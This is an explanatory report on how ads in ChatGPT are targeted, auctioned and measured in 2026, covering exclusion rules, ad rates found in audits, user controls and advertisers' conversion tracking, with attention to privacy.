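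Academic work has concentrated on questions other than these exclusions. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examined who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered how a free chatbot that sold ads based on intimate disclosures could harm queer users. One of their examples was a person who reveals a gambling problem and then gets casino promotions. OpenAI's written rules forbid this, because they ban casino ads and also bar ads from conversations about gambling. But the chatbot in the workshop was hypothetical, so the exercise can't show whether OpenAI enforces either rule.

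A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could create adult accounts on the Free plan and send pairs of messages that ask for the same product, with a sensitive disclosure in only one. One message might ask for running shoes for a beginner, and the other might add that a therapist recommended running for panic attacks. Without the plain message, a missing ad could just mean that no shoe company was advertising that day. If the plain messages regularly drew ads and none of 300 sensitive ones did, the researchers could be about 95 percent confident that ads appear on fewer than 1 percent of sensitive messages like these.

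## How an ad was matched to a conversation, and how often ads appeared

After excluding barred conversations and advertisers, OpenAI decides which of the remaining ads, if any, suits a chat. In February 2026, it explained this choice in a few sentences. By October, it was describing a system with several stages that used advertisers' bids as well as relevance.

### The rule at launch

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it matched submitted ads with "the topic of your conversation, your past chats, and past interactions with ads". If more than one advertiser had a suitable ad, OpenAI would show the most relevant one first. It gave the example of a user who is researching recipes and sees ads for meal kits or grocery delivery. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quoted the passage, including the example, the next day, and Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gave nearly the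 same example.

The three inputs can lead to different ads. If a user asks for quick dinner recipes, OpenAI could pick a meal kit ad based on the topic alone. If the user mentioned being vegetarian in an earlier chat, it could pick a vegetarian kit. If the user has already hidden two ads for meal kits, it could pick a supermarket instead. The launch post doesn't explain how much each input counted.

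In January, OpenAI said it would choose ads based on the current conversation. The launch post added past chats and reactions to earlier ads. Careful readers could have expected this, because the January announcement also promised a way to turn off personalization, which would have had little purpose if OpenAI planned to use only the current chat. But the January description of the test, read alone, implied that ads would depend only on the user's current question.

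Battelle paraphrased OpenAI's privacy pledge as "we will lease it in aggregate and target you personally". "Target you personally" fairly describes the February rule for anyone with personalization on, but "lease it in aggregate" is less fair because advertisers received only totals for their own ads.

The addition no longer applies everywhere. On 31 August, OpenAI wrote that its ads system always uses the current conversation, but what else it uses depends on the country and the user's settings.

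### What $200,000 bought

Press reports put the price of the first ads at about $60 per thousand impressions, and each advertiser had to commit at least $200,000. At that price, the minimum bought about 3.3 million impressions:

$200,000 ÷ $60 × 1,000 ≈ 3,333,000

The ads would have reached fewer than 3.3 million people, because one person can see the same ad several times. OpenAI later cut the minimum purchase to $50,000, which would buy about 833,000 impressions at the same price per impression.

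Early advertisers could not know how many clicks to expect. SE Ranking ran its own ads in ChatGPT for about two weeks in the summer and later published one of the few detailed results. Its ads received 1,263 clicks from more than 97,000 impressions, a rate of 1.3 percent. At that rate, $200,000 would have bought the first advertisers about 43,000 clicks at $4.62 each. But SE Ranking was selling software to marketing professionals, so ads for groceries or hotels may have a different click rate.

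The flat price also made the February rule easy to follow. If every advertiser pays $60, OpenAI earns the same amount whichever ad it shows, so it can choose the most relevant one. Once advertisers offer different amounts, OpenAI's revenue depends on which ad it shows.

### From a flat price to bids

On 5 May, OpenAI began letting advertisers bid and pay for clicks instead of impressions. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes the earlier pricing by impressions as a preliminary way to learn about demand. Small businesses could now buy ads through Ads Manager. Advertising agencies and technology companies could also manage budgets and bids for their clients, but OpenAI still made all decisions about where the ads appeared.

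An advertiser now chooses one of three goals.

| Goal | What the system aims for | What the advertiser pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Views | As many impressions as the budget allows | Impressions |
| Clicks | Visits to the advertiser's website | Clicks |
| Conversions | A result such as a purchase or sign-up | Clicks, in campaigns with click billing |

With the first two goals, the advertiser sets a maximum bid, the most it will pay for a click or for a thousand impressions. OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click. At SE Ranking's click rate, that equals $39 to $65 per thousand impressions, so the old price of $60 is near the top of the range.

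Under the Conversions goal, OpenAI tries to show a shop's ad to people who are likely to buy, but the shop may still pay for every click, including those that don't lead to a purchase.

### Context hints

OpenAI lets advertisers write *context hints*, short descriptions of what they offer, who might want it and when it might be useful. In traditional search advertising, an advertiser instead chooses keywords, and its ad can appear when someone searches for those words. Keywords work less well in a chatbot, where a user might describe a problem over several messages without naming a product.

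A hint for a meal kit might be "people planning high-protein meals after strength training". OpenAI says hints help guide the matching, but they are not exact keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. The system also uses the ad's title, text and landing page.

Hints let an ad reach people who haven't asked for the product. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) gives an example from real ads in ChatGPT. Someone asked "How can I build muscle?", ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and an ad appeared for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. HelloFresh's ads also appeared with questions about recipes, cooking instructions and nutrition.

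Zhang and colleagues then tested whether hints help an ad rank higher. They had no access to OpenAI's system, so they used two kinds of substitute. One compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The other asked a language model to put the competing ads in order. In each test, they ranked the same ads for the same question twice, changing only one ad by adding hints the second time.

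The hints raised ads' rankings in all five datasets. Over more than a million comparisons, they moved an ad up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the dataset and the kind of hint, and raised its chance of coming first by 5 to 14 percentage points. In the dataset of real ads from ChatGPT in the United States, the average ad ranked about seventh without hints and moved up a little less than one place with them.

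Writing more hints helped further. With one combination of models, three hints moved an ad up 1.3 places, and a hundred hints moved it up 3.2. The embedding-based system scored each ad partly on its best-matching hint, so each extra hint gave it another chance of a close match.

These gains probably overstate what advertisers can expect in ChatGPT, because the competing ads in the tests had no hints. If every meal-kit company writes good hints, much of the advantage should disappear. The tests also measured rank, not whether users found the ads relevant. An advertiser that benefits from every extra hint has a reason to describe conversations only loosely connected to its product, and OpenAI then has to filter out the bad matches.

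### A two-bidder example

According to one version of OpenAI's help page for advertisers, the company uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" to choose among eligible ads. In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only enough to beat the runner-up. Relevance weighting adjusts the bids first, so a well-matched ad can beat one with a higher bid.

OpenAI has not published a formula. The simplest version multiplies each bid by a relevance score:

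score = maximum bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

In this invented example, two companies compete for the space below a recipe.

| | Meal kit | Grocery delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum bid per click | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Relevance, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Result | Wins and pays $2.50 per click | Loses |

The meal-kit company wins despite its lower bid. It pays $2.50 because that bid would give it the same score as its rival ($2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0). In a plain second-price auction, the grocery company would have won and paid $3.

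A less relevant ad can still win if the advertiser bids enough. The grocery company, for example, would beat the meal kit by bidding more than $4.80. This differs from the February rule, which ordered competing ads by relevance and didn't mention price. OpenAI never announced that it had replaced that rule, which is still in the launch post.

OpenAI says on its help page that it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and a click is one such outcome. When advertisers pay per click, OpenAI has a reason to favor ads that people are likely to click. Those ads are often relevant, but a striking picture or a big discount can also attract clicks.

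The sentence about the auction is missing from a November copy of the help page. OpenAI probably still runs an auction, because on that page it asks advertisers for maximum bids and offers guidance on whether a bid is competitive, and it also described an auction in October. But the page no longer explains how OpenAI sets the price, and OpenAI could have changed the second-price rule without saying so.

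OpenAI has also tested ads from several advertisers in one box. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that the test covered a small share of ads and used a second-price auction. The test had started by 10 August, when SE Ranking mentioned it. Whether the format breaks the one-ad limit again depends on what OpenAI counts as one ad unit.

### From a recipe request to an ad

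OpenAI published a more technical account of its system in October. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several messages and runs the auctions. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that a separate auction tool, not the model, selects the winning ad and sets its price. These accounts are consistent if the model starts the auction but doesn't choose the winner.

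Suppose a 34-year-old in Ohio on the Free plan asks for a week of high-protein dinners. The first two steps below come from the rules on accounts and conversations, and OpenAI may not apply them in this order. The remaining steps follow EconoTimes' summary.

1. **Account.** The user is in a country with ads, has a plan with ads, and is an adult by both stated and predicted age. On the Plus plan, the same user would see no ad.
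2. **Conversation.** Dinner recipes are not a sensitive topic, and the user has not opened a Temporary Chat. If the user had mentioned recovering from an eating disorder, the placement rule should have kept ads out.
3. **Search.** The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, then looks for ads with similar embeddings. It uses an index that finds close matches quickly without comparing the chat with every ad. The results might include two meal kits, a grocery service, a protein powder and a set of pans.
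4. **Nomination.** A language model interprets the chat and proposes candidates. It might drop the pans, because the user asked about food and not equipment.
5. **Checks.** The system checks each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. It also applies the advertiser's targeting, OpenAI's policies and the campaign's budget, and removes duplicates. One meal-kit company might drop out because it has spent its budget for the day.
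6. **Auction.** The auction tool compares the remaining ads and sets the price. With the invented numbers above, the other meal kit beats the grocery service.
7. **Last check.** The system can still withhold an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.
8. **Display.** The ad appears below the recipes. A different language model writes a neutral introduction for it.

In February, the same request would have gone through the first two steps under the stricter launch rules, and OpenAI would then have chosen the most relevant ad. OpenAI did not describe the stages in between, so they may have existed from the start.

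The search step may explain some of the strangest ads. Embeddings capture general similarity, so they can usefully connect muscle-building with protein meals, but they can also connect a newspaper subscription with a company that sends direct mail. The later relevance checks should remove such poor matches but evidently miss some, because SE Ranking found the newspaper and direct mail pairing in its data.

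It is unclear whether the "conversation" includes ChatGPT's own answer. In the muscle-building example, the answer mentioned protein, which links it to HelloFresh's meals. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), a report from an ad-blocking company, concluded from its own tests that ChatGPT matched ads to the user's prompt and not to the answer. It noted that the answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the advertiser. This doesn't settle the matter, because a system that considered the answer might easily choose an ad from a competitor of the recommended company too.

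Many conversations fail at one of these steps and show no ad. In November, OpenAI was still looking for ways to fill the empty space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI had signed deals with these two companies, whose software lets advertisers set budgets and place bids. OpenAI again kept control of which ads appeared.

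### OpenAI's figures from March

In March, OpenAI said that about 85 percent of Free and Go users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20 percent saw one on a given day. If ads went only to eligible users, as they should have, fewer than 24 percent of that group saw one on a given day.

OpenAI gave no exact figure and did not explain how it counted users. If it counted everyone who had used ChatGPT in the past month, many of them would have seen no ad because they didn't open the app that day. If it counted only people who used ChatGPT that day, the same 20 percent would mean ads were much less common in their conversations.

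The revenue OpenAI reported that month gives a rough idea of how many ads it showed. An annualized $100 million is about $274,000 a day, or about 4.6 million impressions at $60 per thousand. A lower average price would mean more impressions.

### A quarter of shopping questions

SE Ranking's study of commercial prompts is the largest published test of how often ads appear. The company collected the data in the United States on 23 July, using about 2,500 prompts in each subject area. Ads appeared on 12,974 of the 50,006 prompts, or 25.94 percent.

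With so many prompts, chance would move the overall figure by less than half a percentage point, but the choice of prompts matters much more. SE Ranking chose questions with a commercial purpose, such as where to buy a newspaper subscription, while many people use ChatGPT to rewrite emails or help with homework. The result therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary user sees an ad.

SE Ranking also ran each prompt only once. It warns that the same prompt can produce an ad in one session and none in the next, so repeating the prompts might have produced ads for more than 26 percent of them.

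The rate varied widely by subject. Ads appeared on about 38 percent of business prompts and 35 percent of entertainment and hobbies prompts, but on only 15 percent of travel prompts and 13 percent of relationship prompts. SE Ranking had put the same questions to Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google search, where ads appeared on 50 percent of travel prompts and 29 percent of prompts overall, which was similar to ChatGPT's overall rate. Travel companies clearly want to advertise next to such questions, so ChatGPT's low rate for travel probably reflects the small number of advertisers on its new ad service.

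SE Ranking counted 1,159 advertisers in ChatGPT, compared with 2,930 in AI Mode. BestMoney, a comparison site, accounted for at least 13.6 percent of all the ads, and the grocery delivery service Hungryroot accounted for almost 80 percent of those in food and drink. As in OpenAI's recipe example, most food questions with an ad showed one from a grocery seller.

The lack of variety could also affect prices. If Hungryroot often has no close rival, a second-price auction would charge it very little unless OpenAI sets a minimum price. But SE Ranking couldn't see the losing bids, so Hungryroot might instead have won most of its auctions against strong competition.

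### One ad in seven was off topic

SE Ranking found that 14.35 percent of the ads, or about 1,860, had no real connection to the question. To measure this, it turned the questions, ads and answers into embeddings and calculated how similar they were. It then paired ads with random questions from the dataset to see how much similarity would arise by chance. An ad counted as unconnected only if it was no more similar to its own question than ads typically were to random ones.

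This is a low bar for relevance. When SE Ranking's staff checked the results by hand, they found more ads that had passed the test but didn't seem relevant, so they concluded that the true share of irrelevant ads was probably somewhat higher.

The test could also be too harsh, because an ad based on a user's past chats may suit the user even if it has nothing to do with the current question. SE Ranking doesn't describe the accounts it used or say whether they had any chat history, so the number of mismatches this could explain is unknown.

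Some subjects did much worse than others.

| Subject | Share of ads that were off topic |
|---|---|
| Pets | 2.6% |
| Travel | 4% |
| Healthcare | 5% |
| Relationships | 51.1% |
| News & Politics | 54.2% |

The two worst results may be due as much to OpenAI's bans as to poor matching. When SE Ranking asked for the best dating apps for a serious relationship, it saw an ad for Quince, which sells clothing and beauty products. A dating app would have been the obvious match, but OpenAI bans both dating app ads and political ads. Many of the most relevant advertisers are therefore missing on these subjects, and the system can show either a weak match or no ad.

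OpenAI could leave more conversations without ads by checking relevance more strictly. This would remove the clothing ad, but OpenAI would lose the income from it. SE Ranking suggests that OpenAI may place ads in loosely related conversations when there aren't enough close matches, though it has no direct evidence for this.

SE Ranking has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service that tracks ads in ChatGPT and AI Mode. It also stopped running its own ads after they produced very few sign-ups. Neither fact gives it an obvious reason to inflate the share of irrelevant ads, and its published method is detailed enough for another company to repeat the test. However, the 14.35 percent figure depends on the similarity score below which SE Ranking counted an ad as off topic, and it did not publish the exact score.

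### The audit of 91 simulated accounts

The main academic study of the ads is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa, published on 5 August. The researchers used simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on the characteristics of real neighborhoods. They held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts, an average of about 1,400 conversations per account.

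They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. According to Communicate, retailers and companies in the information sector accounted for about 57 percent of the ads, most of which promoted the company rather than a particular product. Zhang and colleagues, who reused the data, give the exact number of conversations as 127,801, which means there were 2.8 ads per hundred conversations, far below SE Ranking's rate.

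The ads also rotated. Zhang and colleagues found 109 prompts that had drawn ads from at least two brands, and each of these had drawn about ten different ads on average. Testing a question once therefore reveals very little about which companies advertise beside it.

The researchers' most important result concerns income. The odds that an account received an ad fell by about 2 percent for every $1,000 increase in median household income, an odds ratio of 0.98. This sounds small, but it adds up over the range of American incomes. For a difference of $50,000, the odds shrink to about 36 percent of what they were:

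0.98 ^ 50 ≈ 0.36

If an account in a poorer neighborhood saw ads in 4 percent of its conversations, a similar account in a neighborhood with incomes $50,000 higher would see them in about 1.5 percent. This estimate assumes that the odds apply to single conversations and that the effect is equally strong at every income. Rounding also matters, because odds ratios of 0.975 and 0.985 both round to 0.98 but would leave 28 and 47 percent of the original odds over a $50,000 difference.

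The pattern appeared across racial groups. The researchers found no statistically significant link between race and ads but cautioned that their sample was too small for firm conclusions about racial differences.

They could not explain the income result. According to Communicate, possible causes include differences between the accounts' conversations, advertisers' targeting, and the commercial value the system assigns to different audiences. OpenAI doesn't list income among the information it uses to choose ads, but it does use general location, so ads could still differ between richer and poorer neighborhoods. For example, a discount retailer might advertise only near its stores.

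The small number of accounts is a weakness. Incomes differed between accounts, not between conversations, so for the question of income the sample size is closer to 91 than to 127,801, the number of conversations. OpenAI was also still changing the test and introducing it gradually, so an account could have seen more ads for reasons unrelated to its supposed owner. The result is a good reason to repeat the audit with more accounts, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI or its advertisers deliberately target poorer people.

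### Why the rates differ

The three main measurements seem to disagree, but they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Free and Go users who saw an ad on a given day | Under 20% |
| SE Ranking, 23 July | Commercial prompts with an ad | 25.94% |
| Lurie and colleagues, published in August | Ads per hundred conversations | 2.8 |

A user can have several conversations a day, and each is another chance to see an ad. If every conversation had a 2.8 percent chance of showing an ad, a user would have about a 13 percent chance of seeing at least one ad in a day with five conversations, and about a 25 percent chance in a day with ten. The audit's low rate is therefore compatible with OpenAI's figure.

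Differences in conversation topics can explain much of the gap between the audit and SE Ranking. If one in ten of a person's questions is commercial, a quarter of those get an ad, and other questions get none, ads would appear on 2.5 percent of that person's questions. The real share of commercial questions may be quite different, and the researchers' 335 prompts were not a random sample of ordinary use.

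Ads also became more common over the year. *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reported that the share of responses with ads rose significantly within about two weeks in July, while more brands began buying ads. A test in late July would have found more ads than the same test a month earlier.

Adblock Plus counted 25 million blocked ads on ChatGPT between 30 April and 17 August, an average of about 1.6 million a week, with almost 2.8 million in the last week. Part of the rise could come from more people using the ad blocker. The company doesn't report how many responses its users received, so its count can't be turned into a rate, but it changed in the same direction as Seer's.

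OpenAI could publish a better figure than any of these, because it knows how many responses Free and Go users receive and how many of those responses have an ad. Its figure from March covers only the first weeks of the test in one country, before OpenAI introduced bids for clicks, ads for logged-out users and ads during image generation.

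## What users could control and what advertisers received

OpenAI gave users controls over ads from the first day of the test. Most of these controls affect which ads a user sees, and only a few affect whether they see ads at all.

### The menu on each ad

The smallest controls are in the three-dot menu on the ad itself. OpenAI lists four options in its October help article.

| Option | What it does |
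|---|---|
| Hide ad | Dismisses this ad |
| Report ad | Hides the ad and sends it to OpenAI's staff for review |
| About this ad | Explains why the user is seeing it |
| Ask ChatGPT | Shows the ad to ChatGPT, which otherwise can't see it, so that the user can ask about it |

OpenAI doesn't promise that hiding an ad will prevent more ads from the same advertiser. With personalization on, OpenAI can consider the dismissal when choosing later ads. With personalization off, it says it ignores a user's ad history, so hiding one meal-kit ad should not affect whether another appears under the next recipe. People who turn off personalization for privacy therefore also give up this way to influence which ads they see.

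Hiding, reporting, viewing or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But questions asked through "Ask ChatGPT" become part of an ordinary conversation, which ChatGPT can refer to later if the user allows it to use chat history. OpenAI can also use past chats to choose ads, so someone who asks ChatGPT whether an advertised mattress is overpriced might see more mattress ads.

### What the settings change

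The ad settings were available when the test began. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026) includes Juozas Kaziukėnas's description of them. A History tab listed the ads a user had seen, and an Interests tab stored what OpenAI had learned from the user's reactions to ads. OpenAI now calls the Interests tab Topics.

A button marked "Delete ads data" clears both lists. OpenAI stops using the data to choose ads, but may keep it for up to 30 days. The button doesn't delete chats, so OpenAI could learn the same interests again from old conversations. To prevent that, the user also has to stop OpenAI from using past chats for ads.

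Users have two switches that control what OpenAI uses to choose an ad. One turns off all ad personalization, and the other stops only the use of past chats and memory.

| Information | Both switches on | Past chats and memory off | Personalization off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ad history and topics | Yes | Yes | No |
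| Past chats and memory | Yes | No | No |

Ads continue in all three cases. In February, the settings panel included a note that users who turned off personalization would still see ads based on their current chat. OpenAI doesn't claim that they will see fewer ads.

The current chat can also contain a lot of personal information. Some people use one conversation for weeks to ask every question about a house move or a new job. OpenAI says it can use the whole "chat thread" to choose ads and gives no limit on how far back it looks. If personalization is off, starting a new chat would limit what OpenAI could use.

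OpenAI describes personalization as something users can turn off, which suggests it is on by default outside the parts of Europe with special rules. People who had already disabled ChatGPT's memory got some protection without doing anything further. Kaziukėnas, who had disabled it, found the switch for past chats and memory grayed out.

### Removing ads without paying

Free users can remove ads by accepting tighter limits, an option OpenAI calls Ads-Free. The steps are:

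1. Open Settings and select "Ads controls".
2. Select "Change plan to go ad-free".
3. Choose "Reduce message limits".
4. Confirm the change.

The button in the third step is named after the option's drawback rather than its benefit. OpenAI's launch post mentioned only one drawback, fewer free messages a day. The October help article adds that users may lose some tools, such as image generation and deep research (which searches many sources and writes a report).

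OpenAI doesn't say how many messages users keep if they turn off ads, so they have to switch to find out whether the limit is acceptable. A reporter who tried the option in August called the company "evasive" about the details in TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*. The reporter expected an ad under an answer to be mildly irritating, but running out of messages halfway through a conversation to be considerably worse.

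Users who turn ads off can turn them back on at any time through the same settings. When they reach a limit and want to send another message, ChatGPT may also show a banner with buttons to upgrade or to "Show ads". That second button can bring ads back in one click, while turning them off takes several steps.

Go subscribers can't use the option. OpenAI's only explanation is that it belongs to the Free plan. The exchange would also make little sense on Go, since subscribers pay mainly for higher limits. They can move down to Free and give up those limits, or move up to Plus.

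The table shows the choices at US prices from January 2026.

| Choice | Monthly price | What the user gives up | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, personalization off | $0 | Ads that may be more relevant | Yes |
| Free, using a Temporary Chat | $0 | Memory and saved history for that chat | None in that chat |
| Free, Ads-Free option | $0 | Messages and some tools | None |
| Go | $8 | Nothing from the Free plan | Yes |
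| Plus | $20 | Nothing from the Free plan | None |
| Pro | $200 | Nothing from the Free plan | None |

Temporary Chats have the fewest drawbacks of any way to avoid ads for a single question, though OpenAI doesn't present them as a way to avoid ads. They suit quick questions, such as one about shoes, but not conversations the user needs to return to later.

OpenAI promised in January that it would always offer a way to avoid ads. It has since strengthened that promise in a help article, which includes "a free no-ads option with additional limits" as well as ad-free paid plans. But OpenAI also warns in the article that the ways to avoid ads may vary by region and over time. It has never set a minimum for the free option, so it could cut that option to a handful of messages a day and still keep the promise.

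### Low dismissal rates and unchanged trust

OpenAI claimed in March that users dismissed few ads and that trust was unaffected, but it didn't publish a dismissal rate, explain how it measured trust or say whom it had asked.

A dismissal rate could mean the share of ads that users hide or the share of users who have ever hidden one, and the two can be very different. Suppose users hide one ad in 200. That is a rate of 0.5 percent, which most people would call low. But if each ad has the same chance of being hidden, about 39 percent of users would hide at least one of the first hundred they see:

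1 − 0.995 ^ 100 ≈ 0.39

A small number of dismissals also doesn't show that people like the ads. Users have to open a menu to hide an ad but can ignore it without any effort. People who strongly dislike ads may choose the Ads-Free option, upgrade or stop using ChatGPT, and none of these counts as a dismissal. The number of users who choose Ads-Free would be a better sign of how much people mind ads, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

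The strength of the trust claim depends on which users OpenAI compared. If it randomly withheld ads from some eligible users and asked both groups how much they trusted ChatGPT, similar levels of trust would be good evidence that ads did not reduce it, at least in the first weeks. If it only tracked average trust among all users, it could easily have missed a drop among those who saw ads, because fewer than one in five Free and Go users saw one on a given day.

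In August, OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" during the global rollout. This claim is weaker than the one in March, because a measure can fall and still be strong. OpenAI again gave no figures.

### What advertisers could see in February

In the launch post, OpenAI promised that advertisers would see only totals and would have no access to users' chats, memories or personal details. A shop might learn that its ad had 10,000 impressions and 130 clicks, but not who clicked or what they had asked.

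Advertisers still can't see the conversations that trigger their ads, or the search queries that OpenAI's system derives from those conversations. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI doesn't plan to offer reports on individual prompts either.

Advertisers can read only the messages a user sends them through an ad, not the user's other chats.

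Advertisers couldn't tell from views and clicks whether anyone had bought anything. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that it had recently launched two tools that report conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups. One is a *pixel*, a short script that an advertiser adds to its website. The other is the *Conversions API*, which lets the advertiser's own computers send data to OpenAI. OpenAI said that better measurement had been one of the most requested features.

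### How OpenAI links a click to a purchase

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for high-protein dinners, clicks an ad for a meal kit and buys a starter box for $25.99. Two OpenAI guides for advertisers, *Conversion Measurement* and *JavaScript Pixel*, describe how the sale gets into the advertiser's results.

1. **Click.** OpenAI adds a code called *oppref* to the end of the landing page's web address. The code refers to the click.
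2. **Arrival.** The pixel copies the code into a cookie, a small file in the user's browser, so that it's still available when the user moves to another page.
3. **Purchase.** When the user pays, the pixel sends OpenAI the code, the time and the type of event. It can also send the price and a list of products.
4. **Match.** OpenAI uses the code to find the click. It checks that the campaign counts purchases as conversions, and that this one happened soon enough after the click.
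5. **Report.** The meal-kit company sees one more conversion in its campaign total.

The advertiser knows what the customer bought, OpenAI knows where the ad appeared, and the code lets OpenAI connect the two, so the advertiser never needs to read the chat. OpenAI calls the code "privacy-preserving" but doesn't explain in these guides what information it contains.

This arrangement keeps the conversation from the advertiser but gives OpenAI more information about the user. OpenAI would know even without the pixel that someone had asked about dinners and clicked on an ad, but the pixel also lets it learn that the person spent $25.99 on a starter box.

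OpenAI first disclosed in its US privacy policy of 30 April that advertisers could send it purchase data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), revised on 18 May, lists purchase data from advertisers as an example of information the company could receive.

The advertiser controls the main privacy settings for these tools. The pixel is set to treat visitors as consenting to measurement unless the website specifies otherwise or the pixel finds an earlier refusal. An advertiser can also mark a purchase as excluded from "future user-level personalization", but purchases are not excluded by default. This setting strongly suggests that OpenAI may use purchases to choose later ads for the same person.

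It is unclear whether any ChatGPT setting lets users stop OpenAI from using purchases reported by advertisers to choose ads. OpenAI promises that with personalization off, it won't use other chats, ad history or topics for this. Reported purchases aren't on that list, although the natural reading of "personalization off" would cover them too.

### Purchases without a click code

The code can get lost, for example if someone clicks an ad on a phone and later buys the product on a laptop. OpenAI therefore has other ways to link purchases to ads. OpenAI's *Conversions API* lists the customer details an advertiser may send, including:

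- a hashed email address
- a hashed customer number
- city and postal code
- IP address, which identifies an internet connection
- the type of browser

*Hashing* turns an email address into a code of 64 characters. Nobody can simply run the calculation backward, but the same address always produces the same code, so a company that already has the address can hash its own copy and compare the codes. Hashing hides the address from outsiders who don't have it, but OpenAI collects contact details when people create accounts, so it can presumably still recognize its own users.

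The pixel can also collect these customer details automatically from forms it recognizes on the advertiser's website. It hashes them in the browser before sending them. A customer who types an email address at checkout might therefore provide the detail needed to make the connection without returning to ChatGPT.

Advertisers can still send data to OpenAI when a user blocks the pixel. With the Conversions API, the data goes directly from the advertiser's server to OpenAI, so an ad blocker in the user's browser can't stop it. Advertisers can also use the API to report sales made in physical stores or over the phone.

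OpenAI may also credit a conversion to an ad that someone saw but didn't click. OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel* says this "view-through" method is available only to some advertisers. Another version of the *Conversions API* recommends that advertisers support it by sending all their conversions, not just those with a click code.

A shop that followed this advice would send OpenAI purchase records for people who had never clicked a ChatGPT ad. Some might be Plus subscribers, who don't see ads, or might never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI tells advertisers to inform their customers, obtain any consent the law requires and send only data they are permitted to share.

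When OpenAI still can't link a sale to an ad, it may estimate the connection from patterns in other sales. An advertiser's conversion total can therefore include sales that OpenAI never traced to a particular click.

### Customer lists

*Custom audiences* let advertisers use their own customer lists to decide who sees an ad. Kaziukėnas shared screenshots of the feature on 14 May, when only some advertisers had access, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self serve expands* (2026). More advertisers later noticed it in their accounts, as Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Ads rolling out audience lists* reported.

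The advertiser uploads email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising IDs of Android devices, and OpenAI looks for matching users. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* lists three ways to use the matches. The advertiser can show ads only to people on the list, keep ads away from them, or bid between one-tenth and ten times its usual maximum for them. For example, a hotel chain with a maximum bid of $3 per click could bid $6 for past guests.

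Ads Manager doesn't show advertisers which people on a list matched. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target a list or change bids for it. This minimum prevents a business from aiming an ad at one person or a small group, which OpenAI had promised in the launch post to guard against.

OpenAI allows smaller lists for excluding people, but it requires at least 25,000 people to remain after the exclusions. Without this requirement, an advertiser could target 25,001 people and exclude all but one of them.

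OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) also restrict the lists advertisers may upload. The lists must come from the advertiser's own dealings with customers, not from data brokers, and can't include information on subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation or financial distress. OpenAI usually deletes an uploaded file within 24 hours, but the audience it creates from the file remains available for campaigns.

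### What an advertiser can still work out

An advertiser can learn about individual users from their clicks even if OpenAI reports only totals. When a customer arrives from a ChatGPT ad and logs in to a shop's website, the shop can see that the customer uses ChatGPT. It may also be able to guess the subject of the conversation. If a furniture shop writes an ad for people preparing a nursery and gives it a separate landing page, a visitor to that page has probably been asking ChatGPT about babies.

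When someone clicks a link in any targeted ad, the advertiser can guess why that person was shown it. People often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, so a guess based on a ChatGPT ad may reveal more about them.

OpenAI addresses the risk through contracts. Under the *Advertising Terms* (2026), advertisers may use OpenAI's reports only to measure their campaigns. They may not combine the reports with other data to identify people or use data from the ads to build profiles of ChatGPT users. The terms for customer lists also forbid advertisers to use the data to infer sensitive information about anyone.

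These rules would prohibit the furniture shop from adding "probably pregnant" to a customer's record. OpenAI can suspend advertisers that break them, but it would have difficulty noticing a violation inside another company's database. Users can't enforce the terms, because the contract gives no rights to outsiders.

### Does the February promise still describe the practice?

The promise that advertisers can't read chats still matches OpenAI's documents. None of the tools lets advertisers see conversations, and Southern's report suggests that OpenAI is unwilling to share even the search queries it derives from them.

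OpenAI's help article is out of date on what advertisers receive. It still gives views and clicks as examples, although advertisers can now also see purchases and sign-ups. The description is technically accurate because it says "such as" and a total of purchases is also aggregate information. But a user reading it would have no reason to suspect that a shop might report a purchase to OpenAI.

OpenAI also writes that advertisers "only" receive aggregated information about how their ads perform, which is true of the reports in Ads Manager. But the click code refers to an individual click, and OpenAI encourages advertisers to save it and send it back when they report a purchase. At that point the advertiser often knows the customer's name.

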